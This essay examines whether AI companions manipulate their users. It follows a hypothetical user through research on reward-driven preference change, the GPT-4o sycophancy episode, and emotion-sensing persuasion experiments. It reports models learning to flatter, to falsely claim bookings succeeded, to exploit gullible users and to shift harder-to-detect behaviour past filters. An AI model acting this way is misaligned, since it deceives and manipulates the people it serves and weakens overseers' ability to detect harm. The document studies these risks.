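Lena knows that she is talking to software, but critics might say that she must be deceiving herself if she is attached to it. Weber-Guskar examines this argument from self-deception, which rests on the premise that people feel affection only for something they believe has emotions. A companion has none, so an attached user must hold a false belief, and either someone else has deceived her or she has deceived herself.

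Weber-Guskar replies that the user may only be imagining the emotions, as people do when they cry at a film. She admits that the comparison is imperfect, because a film ends after two hours and Anna Karenina never answers the reader, whereas a companion responds every day. Imagining the emotions for years might be hard to distinguish from self-deception. A second reply uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. People may treat a system as having beliefs and desires if this is the best way to predict what it does, without deciding what is going on inside it.

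Lena could apply Dennett's idea to her own companion. If "it wants what's best for me" predicts its replies on evenings when she is tired, she has some reason to trust it. If "it wants me to stay" predicts them better, she has misjudged the companion, even though she never believed it had feelings. Weber-Guskar mentions Oliver Bendel's proposal that robots made for personal relationships should occasionally remind users that they are machines, but Lena wouldn't learn from such reminders why the companion chose Reply D.

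Lena knows what a salesperson wants, even though he rarely explains his techniques, so she can be on her guard. She may not know what her companion's company is testing for. The difference is one of degree, since people don't fully understand each other's motives either, but it matters in judging whether the companion is manipulative, especially for those who define manipulation as hidden influence.

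Telling Lena that the company favours replies that lengthen sessions might not be enough. Under the philosopher Annette Baier's test, which Greenspan discusses, trust is appropriate if it would survive learning what the other party is relying on. Greenspan's counterexample is an academic with a reputation for high standards, whose colleagues put her in charge of a tenure committee because they don't want to be seen criticising the candidate. She may know this, value her standards and agree with her colleagues about the candidate, and still resent being their puppet. Similarly, Lena could still object to the company's practice after being told about it.

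### Who answers for harm

When Ana hurts Lena, Lena can demand an explanation from her. A client can complain to a therapist's professional body, and a customer can go back to the shop. A companion can produce an apology, but it can't compensate Lena or accept a penalty, so any real responsibility has to lie with people at the company. Companies have a familiar, similar responsibility when a sales assistant follows their script. But the assistant could refuse to read a cruel line and, unlike a companion, would share the blame for reading it, which makes the two different in kind.

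Accountability matters for any harm, whether or not manipulation caused it. Manzini and colleagues describe a visually impaired person who decides not to join a healthcare programme because an AI assistant already helps them find their way around a city. If the developer then drops the feature, the user loses both kinds of help, and the developer owes them something even if nobody manipulated them.

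Manzini and colleagues think the reasons behind a therapist's duties also apply to companies whose products meet essential needs, including companionship, but they don't claim that developers have all of those duties. Such companies should reduce the harm of ending a service and work with experts, or else stay out of areas where they lack competence. Friends don't usually charge for companionship as these companies do, though some also make themselves indispensable and then move away.

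### When the company changes the partner

Manzini and colleagues quote a user who preferred an AI partner partly because "a robot has no bad updates". Many Replika users got a bad update in February 2023. Italy's data protection authority had ordered Luka, the company behind the app, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide. According to De Freitas and colleagues, companions that used to flirt back now said "let's change the subject". Users wrote of heartbreak, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before February restore the earlier version.

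De Freitas and colleagues compared users' posts from before and after the update and found reactions typical of losing a partner, including mourning and worse mental health. They also surveyed 101 users, who felt closer to their Replika than to a close human friend. But they recruited these users from Reddit communities about the app, which probably attract people with unusually strong attachments.

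OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-4o, a widely used ChatGPT model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that the company removed it in August 2025 and restored it for paying subscribers after protests. OpenAI (2026) then gave two weeks' notice that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, and the company said complaints about losing its warmth had shaped newer models. Even so, ARY News' *OpenAI officially retires GPT-4o and legacy models* (2026) describes users mourning it on Reddit.

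Lange thinks these cases reveal a difference in kind. In a friendship, what each person contributes is their own. No outsider can decide at will how either of them behaves, or replace one of them while the friendship carries on. An AI companion meets none of these conditions, because the company can set its personality, change it without resistance and end it. The closest human case may be an undercover police officer whose superiors decide how friendly the officer should be with a suspect and when to disappear, but the officer could disobey.

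Lange concludes that it is wrong to design a product that encourages the expectations of a personal relationship while a company keeps this power, unless something outweighs the wrong. The product leads users to expect commitment, but the companion can't keep a commitment. After an unwelcome change, users also can't reconcile with whoever hurt them, because the companion didn't decide to make the change and the company isn't part of the conversation.

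This is mainly a complaint about broken expectations and grief, not manipulation. Luka acted after a regulator's order, and OpenAI retired a model that few people still selected. But a company could use the same power to manipulate people. For instance, shortly before Lena's subscription ran out, it could make her companion express more anxiety about being left. On Greenspan's account, this would be objectionable even if Lena had accepted that the companion might change, because agreeing to updates isn't agreeing to let the company exploit her attachment.

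Lange proposes "continuity assurance" as one safeguard, but a promise to leave companions exactly as they are would also preserve their faults. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made it so flattering that it validated harmful ideas, and OpenAI reversed the change within days. If Lena had met her companion that week, the promise would have preserved the flattery, and she might have been among those who wanted to keep it.

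## Whether a system trained to please can manipulate without intending to

OpenAI didn't intend to make GPT-4o flatter people in April 2025, and nobody at the company behind Lena's companion wrote "Stay a bit, you sound worn out." In both cases people chose a score and a training process to raise it, and that process produced the words. A defender can therefore say there was no manipulator. A critic will answer that this hardly helps Lena if the process can produce the same tactics a manipulator would use.

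### How changing the user can raise the score

This worry is older than today's AI companions. *Unknowable Manipulators* (2017) described keeping people on a social network as a problem for reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The software responded partly to an estimate of the user's mental state. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) warned that a system rewarded for long-term engagement could learn to shift people's preferences without any developer intending it.

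Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, expressed the problem mathematically. A system that collects approval as it goes along is trying to maximise this sum:

U = Σ R(θₜ, sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), for t = 0, 1, 2, …, H − 1

- t numbers the steps, which could be replies or evenings.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps that count towards the total.
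- sₜ is the situation at step t, and sₜ₊₁ is the situation that follows it.
- aₜ is what the system does at step t, such as the reply it gives.
- θₜ is the person's state of mind at step t, including any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect their judgement.
- R is the approval that the person, in that state of mind, gives to what happened.
- Σ means that we add up the approval from every step, and U is the total.

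Training searches for the way of choosing replies that gives the highest average U. Tonight's reply, aₜ, can affect the person's state of mind tomorrow, θₜ₊₁. The system can therefore raise U either by giving better replies to the person as she is or by changing her into someone who approves more readily, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but this also turns him into a believer, who awards 100 points for each one after that. The system breaks even after two steps and is ahead from the third, so over three or more steps the highest-scoring policy is to convert him. Bob's later approval is sincere, so collecting more accurate ratings wouldn't solve the problem.

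We can apply the formula to Lena with some invented numbers. Suppose she rates each evening's conversation from 0 to 1. If the companion uses replies like Reply A, which reminds her that seeing Ana usually helps, she rates the conversations 0.8 and comes back four evenings a week. If it uses replies like Reply D, she rates them 0.7, but she goes out less and comes back six evenings a week.

| | Approval per evening | Evenings per week | Total for the week |
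|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Reply D | 0.7 | 6 | 4.2 |

A developer who tunes the companion on single replies will pick A, because it scores 0.8 and D scores 0.7. A developer who tunes it on the whole week will pick D, because its total is higher, even though Lena likes it less than A each time she hears it. The software doesn't have to represent what a friend is, or that seeing less of Ana leaves Lena with more free evenings, for the developer to make that choice.

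Carroll and colleagues show that a short horizon can also encourage bad influence. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust in the site later, so only a system with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Suppose that after one week of Reply D, Lena notices that staying in makes her feel worse, and she cuts back to three evenings a week. Over four weeks, D would then earn 10.5 and A would earn 12.8, so a developer who tuned the system on four-week totals would pick A. But if she never notices, D's lead grows every week. A longer horizon protects her only if the harm eventually lowers her approval or keeps her away from the system.

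Developers could also change whose approval counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing this and find problems with all of them. If only the person's original preferences count, the system may hold back their growth. A therapy chatbot trained on what a user named Charlie wanted at first might keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. If only the final preferences count, the system has an even stronger incentive to change the person first. A stricter rule would allow a system to influence people only if they would prefer the result to having no system, judged from every one of their possible states of mind. Under that rule, the only policy allowed in Bob's case is to do nothing.

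Kirk and colleagues expect these effects to be much stronger when people see the AI as a social partner and keep talking to it over time. If they are right, AI companions are more prone to the problem than the social networks and recommender systems that earlier researchers worried about.

### What a model learned from simulated approval

The formula shows that a system can gain by changing people, but not that it will learn how to do so in training. In 2024, Williams and colleagues used a simulation to test whether a system would. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave some replies a thumbs up and others a thumbs down. Training then made the kinds of reply that were rated well more likely.

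One of the four settings was the therapy-like conversation in which the model learned to single out gullible users. In another, users asked it to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted this, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. It also learned to discourage people from going, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In a third, users raised political questions, in effect asking the model to assess their opinions, and it learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

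The remaining setting is the closest to the formula. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, earning approval by changing what users did. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic, but they suspect a model could pick out the few real users who would react this way.

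The researchers had trouble preventing the behaviour. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce it, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and discouraged people from booking instead, which is harder to detect. When only 2% of users rewarded bad advice, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. A company that looked only at average behaviour could therefore miss how its product treats a small group of users.

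The simulation doesn't test a case like Lena's week, because Williams and colleagues counted approval over only one or two steps. They tried up to ten, but training became unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm. Their results show that a model can learn to exploit people for quick approval, but not whether it would learn to wear down a friendship because that brings more approval later. Larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. All of these models are now old and small, but the researchers trace the problem to flawed feedback and expect stronger training methods to make the manipulation more effective.

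### The GPT-4o update

A milder case occurred with real users the following spring. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update the company released on 24 and 25 April flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

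OpenAI had trained the model on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also found that memory of earlier chats sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

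Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial measured roughly what the new reward signal was designed to raise, so we'd expect a more flattering model to do well in it.

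This is good evidence that approval can change a widely used product in ways its developer doesn't want. The exact cause is less certain, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The company also didn't report how many people had acted on bad advice.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change would help if people tire of flattery, as Lena does in the month when she cuts back. It could make things worse if the company measured satisfaction by how often people return, because Reply D does better on that measure. Asking Lena some weeks later whether she was glad she had stayed in would better reflect her considered interests, although the companion might have influenced her answer by then.

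### What agreement does to people

The formula assumes that replies change the people who receive them. Experiments on sycophancy have tested this. Cheng and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in Science in March 2026, first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The study also tested them on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. A Reddit verdict isn't proof of wrongdoing, but the models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

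In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that was less inclined to agree. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger among other participants, who read replies to imagined conflicts. It made no clear difference whether these participants believed the reply came from a person or an AI. An earlier version of the paper suggests that the effects may have occurred because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

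Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions right after a conversation, not what they later did. Stanford (2026) quotes Cheng's worry that people will lose the skills they need for difficult social situations, but a study of a single conversation can't show that. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, looked for longer-lasting effects. For three weeks, 1,364 US adults either used no AI or talked every other day about personal matters with a chatbot that agreed with them, challenged them or stayed neutral.

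By the end, people with the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others. They seem to have changed how they compared other people with the chatbot. The neutral group felt more understood by other humans than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the agreeable group, that gap was only 0.13 points, and the narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction.

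This resembles the change in Lena's state of mind that makes Reply D effective. If an evening with Ana feels a little less satisfying, the companion becomes more attractive by comparison, even though it hasn't improved. But the effect was small, and the researchers treated social satisfaction as an exploratory measure. They also instructed the chatbot to agree, so the study shows that agreeable replies can change users, but not that training leads a system to find and exploit this effect.

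It is also unclear whether the appeal of such replies fades. In the four-week trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, people's early enthusiasm had mostly gone by the end. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt increasingly understood by the agreeable chatbot over three weeks, even though it remembered nothing from earlier sessions. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot, unlabelled, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to praise its objectivity.

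Developers who rely on users' impressions may mistake sycophancy for attunement. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people consistently associated sycophancy with empathy, and it cites earlier work in which training models to be empathetic made them more sycophantic. A developer who tries to make a companion a better listener could therefore end up with one that agrees too much.

### Human manipulators without a plan

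If training favours a reply because of how it changes people, that might count as manipulation even if the system has no plan to manipulate. Philosophers have questioned whether manipulation always requires a plan, even in humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Marcia Baron's view that someone can manipulate by aiming to get another person to do what they want while being reckless about how they do it. In her view, the manipulator needn't be aware of having this aim.

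Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks are neglecting her. The presents seem to be an attempt to make them feel guilty, though Joan does not consciously intend this. Manne thinks people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to. Those who believe manipulation must be conscious can deny that Joan manipulates anyone, but they would have difficulty explaining why young children sometimes seem manipulative before they are capable of complicated intentions.

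Joan still wants her relatives' attention, even if she doesn't admit to herself what the presents are for. Her case suggests that manipulation may require less self-awareness than we thought, but it doesn't show that something without wants can manipulate, so the argument about software needs another step.

Baron's account doesn't need that step if we apply it to the company. The people who ran the product tests wanted Lena to have longer sessions, and they accepted whatever wording achieved that. If they gave no thought to how the winning replies worked, they were reckless in pursuing that aim. On this view, they manipulated Lena through Reply D, whether or not the software did. If they had looked carefully for harmful tactics and missed this one, the charge of recklessness would be much weaker.

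### If manipulation requires intent

By contrast, Reply D isn't manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition, because nobody meant to exploit Lena's tiredness. Requiring intent reserves the word for conduct that people can be blamed for in the usual way, and it fits the feeling that a manipulated person is the target of somebody's scheme.

The definition also creates a loophole. The company would be manipulating tired users if a manager wrote Reply D to exploit them, but not if the same manager set up a test that found the same sentence and never asked why it worked. A defender of the definition could accept this and say that the manager in the second case is guilty of something else, such as negligence. Lena could then still complain, but not that anyone had manipulated her.

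Software might also have intentions in a weaker sense. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats intent as one of four features to look for, along with incentives, covertness and harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a proposal that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition distinguishes systematic influence from accidents without assuming that software thinks as people do. The test that selected Reply D would probably not qualify, because it only compared scores. A companion that worked out how to keep Lena at home would be more likely to qualify.

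Williams and colleagues looked for such reasoning by letting a trained model write notes before it replied. The notes almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often showed that the model was willing to deceive people for their supposed benefit. This looks like planning, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply. The researchers compare the notes to motivated reasoning, in which people find elaborate justifications for what they were already inclined to do. If the comparison is right, the model is a little like Joan in giving a respectable explanation for behaviour that has another cause.

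### If manipulation doesn't require intent

Dropping the requirement of intent altogether goes too far. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a post by Pepp and colleagues on a Cardiff University blog, illustrates why with the example of Daniel, who has been sober for three months and has left a relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner and is suddenly desperate to get drunk. The stranger has affected him in a way that bypasses his judgement, but clearly hasn't manipulated him.

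Pepp and colleagues therefore add a condition. A behaviour is manipulative if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if this tendency is part of the reason the behaviour exists. The stranger's face doesn't meet the added condition, because its effect on Daniel isn't why it looks the way it does. They also imagine an Instagram algorithm that shows people extremist videos because such videos keep them watching, even when they are repelled. Its engineer only meant to match people with things that interested them, but the algorithm still manipulates viewers, because its effect on them explains why it shows the videos.

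Reply D clearly meets the added condition, since the company's tests favoured it for its effect on tired users. Whether it bypasses Lena's judgement is less clear. The sentence mentions a real reason to stay in, and she could weigh it and go out anyway. On this account, the reply would not be manipulation if tired users stayed because it had reminded them that they needed rest, but it probably would be if they stayed because a sympathetic voice made it hard to leave. A company could look into this by asking users the next day whether they had wanted to stay.

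The encyclopedia cites Pepp and colleagues for the more cautious view that technologies manipulate only in a looser sense than people do. The post goes further and says that algorithms "really can manipulate people". Sven Nyholm draws a sharper distinction between technologies and people, calling what technologies do "manipulation-like". On his view, Reply D could resemble manipulation closely enough to worry us without fully qualifying as manipulation. Lena would have much the same reasons to want the reply changed, but it would make little sense for her to resent the software as she might resent Ana.

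### Influence chosen without regard to reasons

Michael Klenk's account fits product testing most closely. In a 2021 article on careless influence, Klenk wrote that people act manipulatively when they aim to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method and disregard whether that method shows the target any reasons to do so. A typical manipulator would have used the method even if it had shown none. Since this definition still required an aim, it was unclear whether software could qualify.

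In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) replaced the requirement that manipulation have an aim with the requirement that it have a function. A website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of keeping customers, even if we can't find anyone who intended this. On this account, influence is manipulative if its function is to affect people and the goal of revealing reasons to them doesn't explain why that method is used. Klenk now speaks of indifference rather than carelessness, because manipulators can be very careful about what works.

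Reply D is manipulative on this account. The company's tests selected it because it kept people in the app, and would have selected it even if staying in had been bad for every tired user. It mentions a reason, but it wasn't selected for that. Klenk suggests checking such cases by asking what method the influencer would have chosen to reveal reasons. A companion trying to show Lena her reasons would presumably have mentioned both that she was tired and that seeing Ana usually helps.

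Klenk's account may count too much as manipulation. In the worked example, Reply A gives Lena a good reason to go out, but a developer who tunes on single replies picks it because it scores 0.8. On Klenk's account it would then seem to be manipulative too, whereas on Pepp and colleagues' account it would not, because it doesn't bypass her judgement. Klenk acknowledges the risk of classing too much generative AI as manipulative.

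A defender could answer that users may approve of Reply A because it shows them a reason, so its reasons do help explain why it won. Developers could test this by checking whether people still rate such replies highly when the reason offered is false or irrelevant. If the ratings stay the same, users aren't approving of the replies because they give good reasons. Klenk also doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition. He thinks parents often manipulate young children and are usually right to. Calling Reply A manipulative therefore wouldn't by itself mean it was wrong, but critics of companions would then need a separate argument that Reply D is wrong.

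### Where responsibility falls

People at the company remain responsible whichever account we accept. Pepp and colleagues call the algorithm itself the manipulator, but they conclude that companies must take suitable precautions before releasing it. The encyclopedia mentions that an algorithm might be manipulative because its designer didn't take enough care to prevent it. Even if Reply D isn't manipulation, the company chose what to measure, and only the company could see all the results.

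Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* by comparing chatbots with fiction. Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* was followed by reports of suicides among young men, but a novelist can't see how each reader reacts or rewrite the ending for them. Video game makers can watch how people play and release updates. Chatbot companies have less control over the story than game makers do, because users help create it, but they can still set limits, monitor use and change the product after release. Voinea and colleagues argue that this makes companies morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harms, even though they can't control every reply.

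Voinea and colleagues note that Character.AI shows users a notice saying that everything its characters say is made up. Such a notice may correct a false belief, but it probably isn't enough, because in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, sycophantic advice influenced people about equally whether they thought it came from a human or an AI.

Users also contribute to this, since their ratings help train the model. But Lena cannot know how her ratings will combine with everyone else's, or that returning on a lonely evening counts in favour of Reply D. Asking users to give wiser feedback would put the burden on the people who know least about its effects.

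How much blame the company deserves depends on what it knew. A team that chose session length as its measure before anyone had studied the effects might have made an honest mistake. The risk is now well known, so a team that makes the same choice without checking for harm is at least careless. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, then reversed it within days and accepted that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly. If the team behind Lena's companion learned that Reply D works by keeping tired people away from their friends, and kept it because it raises the weekly total, the team would be using the reply for that effect. That would count as manipulation even for those who think manipulation requires intent.

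## Whether reading emotions makes a system more persuasive

Lena's companion inferred from her voice that she was low, and it could reply, "Stay a bit, you sound worn out." The inference made the companion more persuasive only if this reply was more likely to keep her at home than what it would have said without the inference. To test this, researchers must compare the same system with and without information about people's emotions, and few have done so. There is much more evidence on how accurately software infers emotion and how persuasive chatbots are in general.

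### How well software infers emotion

Many commercial systems have relied on the idea that each emotion has its own facial expression, such as a scowl for anger. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* and rejected this idea. For a scowl to reveal anger, people have to scowl most of the time when they're angry and rarely when they aren't. In a meta-analysis of 47 studies and 3,599 people, the expected expression appeared in only 19% of emotional events on average, so the first condition fails. We know less about the second, because most studies didn't report how often people made an expression without feeling the matching emotion.

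Faces still carry some information. Barrett and colleagues accept that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they think the meaning of a scowl depends heavily on the situation. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* is more optimistic. It examined people's reactions to 2,185 videos and found that the average reaction to a video could predict the average feeling it produced, though individuals varied a great deal. A film studio could use such an average to learn which scene saddens audiences, but a companion couldn't use it to learn how Lena feels tonight.

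Voices are also difficult to read. For *VocalAffectBench*, Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) asked people to record short scripts in different emotions, with wording that would suit any of them. Six commercial systems then gave each of 280 clips one of seven labels. The best system was right 44.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. All six leaned towards "neutral", which made up 45% of their answers but only a seventh of the clips. On average, the systems recognised 38% of the sad clips, though the best recognised 70%. When they answered "sad", they were right 37% of the time on average.

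These were acted performances without background noise, and a reviewer had removed any that were unclear. Everyday speech is noisier and less clear. A single accuracy figure can also mislead. In *Lessons Learnt*, a 2025 study of natural speech, one version of the system labelled 60.5% of clips correctly but scored only 0.355 out of 1 on a measure that gives each of eight emotions equal weight. It did well on common emotions and badly on rare ones.

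Accuracy figures can also overstate how well a system reads emotions. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026), three models averaged 85% to 87% accuracy per emotion on recordings of patients and their families. This measure includes cases where a model correctly labels an emotion as absent. If fear occurs in 5% of recordings, a model that never detects it still scores 95% for fear. The models failed to recognise the rarer emotions, but human annotators also agreed least on those, so the right answer isn't always clear.

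Language models can also infer emotion from what people write. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) collected more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which people named their own feelings. They hid the emotion words and asked 14 models to supply them. The models rarely found the exact word, though some identified the basic emotion behind it. A model might miss "panicked" but still recognise fear, which may be enough for an AI companion to decide whether to comfort someone.

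In *PERSO*, Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, using a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. Given the post and one reply, a model had to choose which of four emotions the poster would express next. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right 59% of the time, and three human volunteers averaged 60% on a sample of the questions. The same model correctly forecast 83% of the posters' beliefs. Software that reads text may predict emotions about as well as an ordinary stranger, which is not very well, but three volunteers are too few for a firm comparison.

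### Wrong inferences that still work

Zamani and colleagues also showed the models two replies to the same post and asked which one had changed the poster's mind. The most successful model, a version of Qwen 3.5, chose correctly 76% of the time, although it had correctly forecast only 41% of the emotions. It could often identify what would persuade people without predicting how they would feel. Length may explain part of its success, since the persuasive replies were 56% longer on average. It was still the best model when the researchers left out the pairs that differed most in length.

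A companion could likewise misread Lena and still influence her. If her voice is flat because she has a cold, the companion might infer sadness and answer more gently, and the gentler answer may still keep her at home. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) draws a similar distinction in research on faces, between how accurately people read someone's feelings and how they react to that person's outward expression.

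The company's product tests don't require an accurate inference either. If users with flat voices tend to stay when the companion asks them to, the tests will favour asking, whether those users are sad, tired or ill. The software only needs a signal that predicts what people will do, even if the company mislabels it. But errors can also make a companion less persuasive, because hearing "You sound worn out" may only irritate someone who feels fine.

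Language models adapt to emotional subjects without any sensors or special instructions. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between users and five models. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of the models' replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% of their replies overall. The researchers counted encouragement as a persuasive technique, but their list of techniques was so broad that all but three of 7,657 replies contained at least one. Because the users were simulated, the study couldn't test whether any of these techniques changed what people think. But the results suggest that a companion that doesn't read emotions would be hard to find for comparison, because a language model responds to the feelings in a message just by responding to the message.

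### The hidden heartbeat experiment

Wei and colleagues got around this problem by adding information from outside the conversation. Their chatbot could receive heart-rate and pupil data from a virtual-reality headset, and the researchers could withhold the data without changing what the wearer saw. They recruited 24 people aged 18 to 40 through university channels. Each person rated 20 statements on subjects such as education and the cost of living, then picked four they had a clear view on. The chatbot argued against those views in four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes, speaking no more than two sentences at a time.

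During the first two conversations, participants didn't know that the chatbot could use their body signals. It received the signals in only one of the two, and the order varied between participants. The researchers then told participants about the sensing and had them talk with the chatbot twice more, again once with the signals and once without.

Before the researchers revealed the sensing, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't, a difference of 1.42 points (margin of error 0.66 to 2.17). Participants also rated their agreement with each statement again after discussing it. Across the whole session, their opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without it (26%). These figures exclude three conversations in which the participant started out neutral. On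 average, sensing added 0.57 points of movement on the seven-point scale.

Once participants knew about the sensing, its advantage in the ratings shrank to 0.33 points, which could easily be chance. But there was no clear sign that their opinions moved less. One participant knew that the chatbot was using body signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". Disclosure always came halfway through the session, so the researchers can't separate its effect from that of having already argued with the chatbot twice. If disclosure doesn't make people harder to persuade, that would be discouraging for anyone who sees it as a legal remedy.

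A more serious problem is that the instruction to adapt to emotion might have made GPT-4 Turbo more persuasive even without the body signals. In conversations with sensing, the model received the signals and was told to infer the person's state and adapt to it. In the others, it received neither the signals nor the instruction. In the researchers' preliminary test, replies clearly adapted to emotion only when the model had both, which suggests that the signals contributed something, but the judges in that test didn't rate persuasiveness.

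The chatbot also asked fewer questions with sensing. In an average conversation, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without sensing. Participants may simply have found statements more convincing than repeated questions. A follow-up study could keep the instruction but secretly give the model someone else's heartbeat. If the chatbot were just as persuasive, its success would have little to do with reading the person it was talking to.

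The sample was small, each conversation covered a different topic, and the researchers measured opinions within minutes. GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model. A newer one might make better use of heartbeat data, or argue so well without it that the data would add little. The experiment is some evidence that hidden sensing can change the outcome of a conversation, but it doesn't establish that accurate emotion reading caused the change.

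### Measuring manipulation at Google DeepMind

Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro no sensors, but their studies were far larger, with more than 10,000 participants. They measured process harm by counting how often the model's replies contained any of eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. They measured outcome harm separately, by recording changes in what people believed and did. If Lena laughed at Reply C, "I'll be alone all evening if you go", and went out anyway, there would be process harm without outcome harm. The researchers couldn't ethically cause serious damage, so the outcomes they measured stand in for harm and weren't necessarily harmful themselves.

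Participants gave an initial view on a scale from 0 to 100. They discussed a public policy, split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or compared two invented health supplements. Some talked to the model for at least five exchanges, while the comparison group read the one-sided cards. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues to reach its covert goal. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

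The table shows the odds of each outcome for people who talked to the model, divided by the odds for people who read the cards. A figure of 1 means no difference. The first figure in each cell is for the model told to use manipulative cues, and the second is for the model given only the goal.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held the favoured view more strongly | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
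| Switched to the favoured side | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or sought advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Among people in the finance studies who initially disagreed with the model, 65% switched sides after talking to the version instructed to manipulate, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. This is a large effect, but the switching rate was nearly twice as high, not more than three times as high, as the odds ratio of 3.44 could be misread to mean.

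The cards were also a weaker comparison for the model in finance, where they strengthened the views of only 17% of the people who were neutral or already leaned toward the cards' position, compared with 58% in health. Effects on action were less consistent than effects on belief. The policy conversations led more people to sign petitions, but the increase in donations was too small to distinguish from chance. In health, neither version clearly changed what people did.

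Using more manipulative cues didn't reliably make the model more effective. In the policy conversations, it used far more of them when told to, but was about equally effective either way. The same instruction made it better at strengthening beliefs about finance, and at both strengthening and reversing beliefs about health. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, so we can't tell whether the cues explain these differences.

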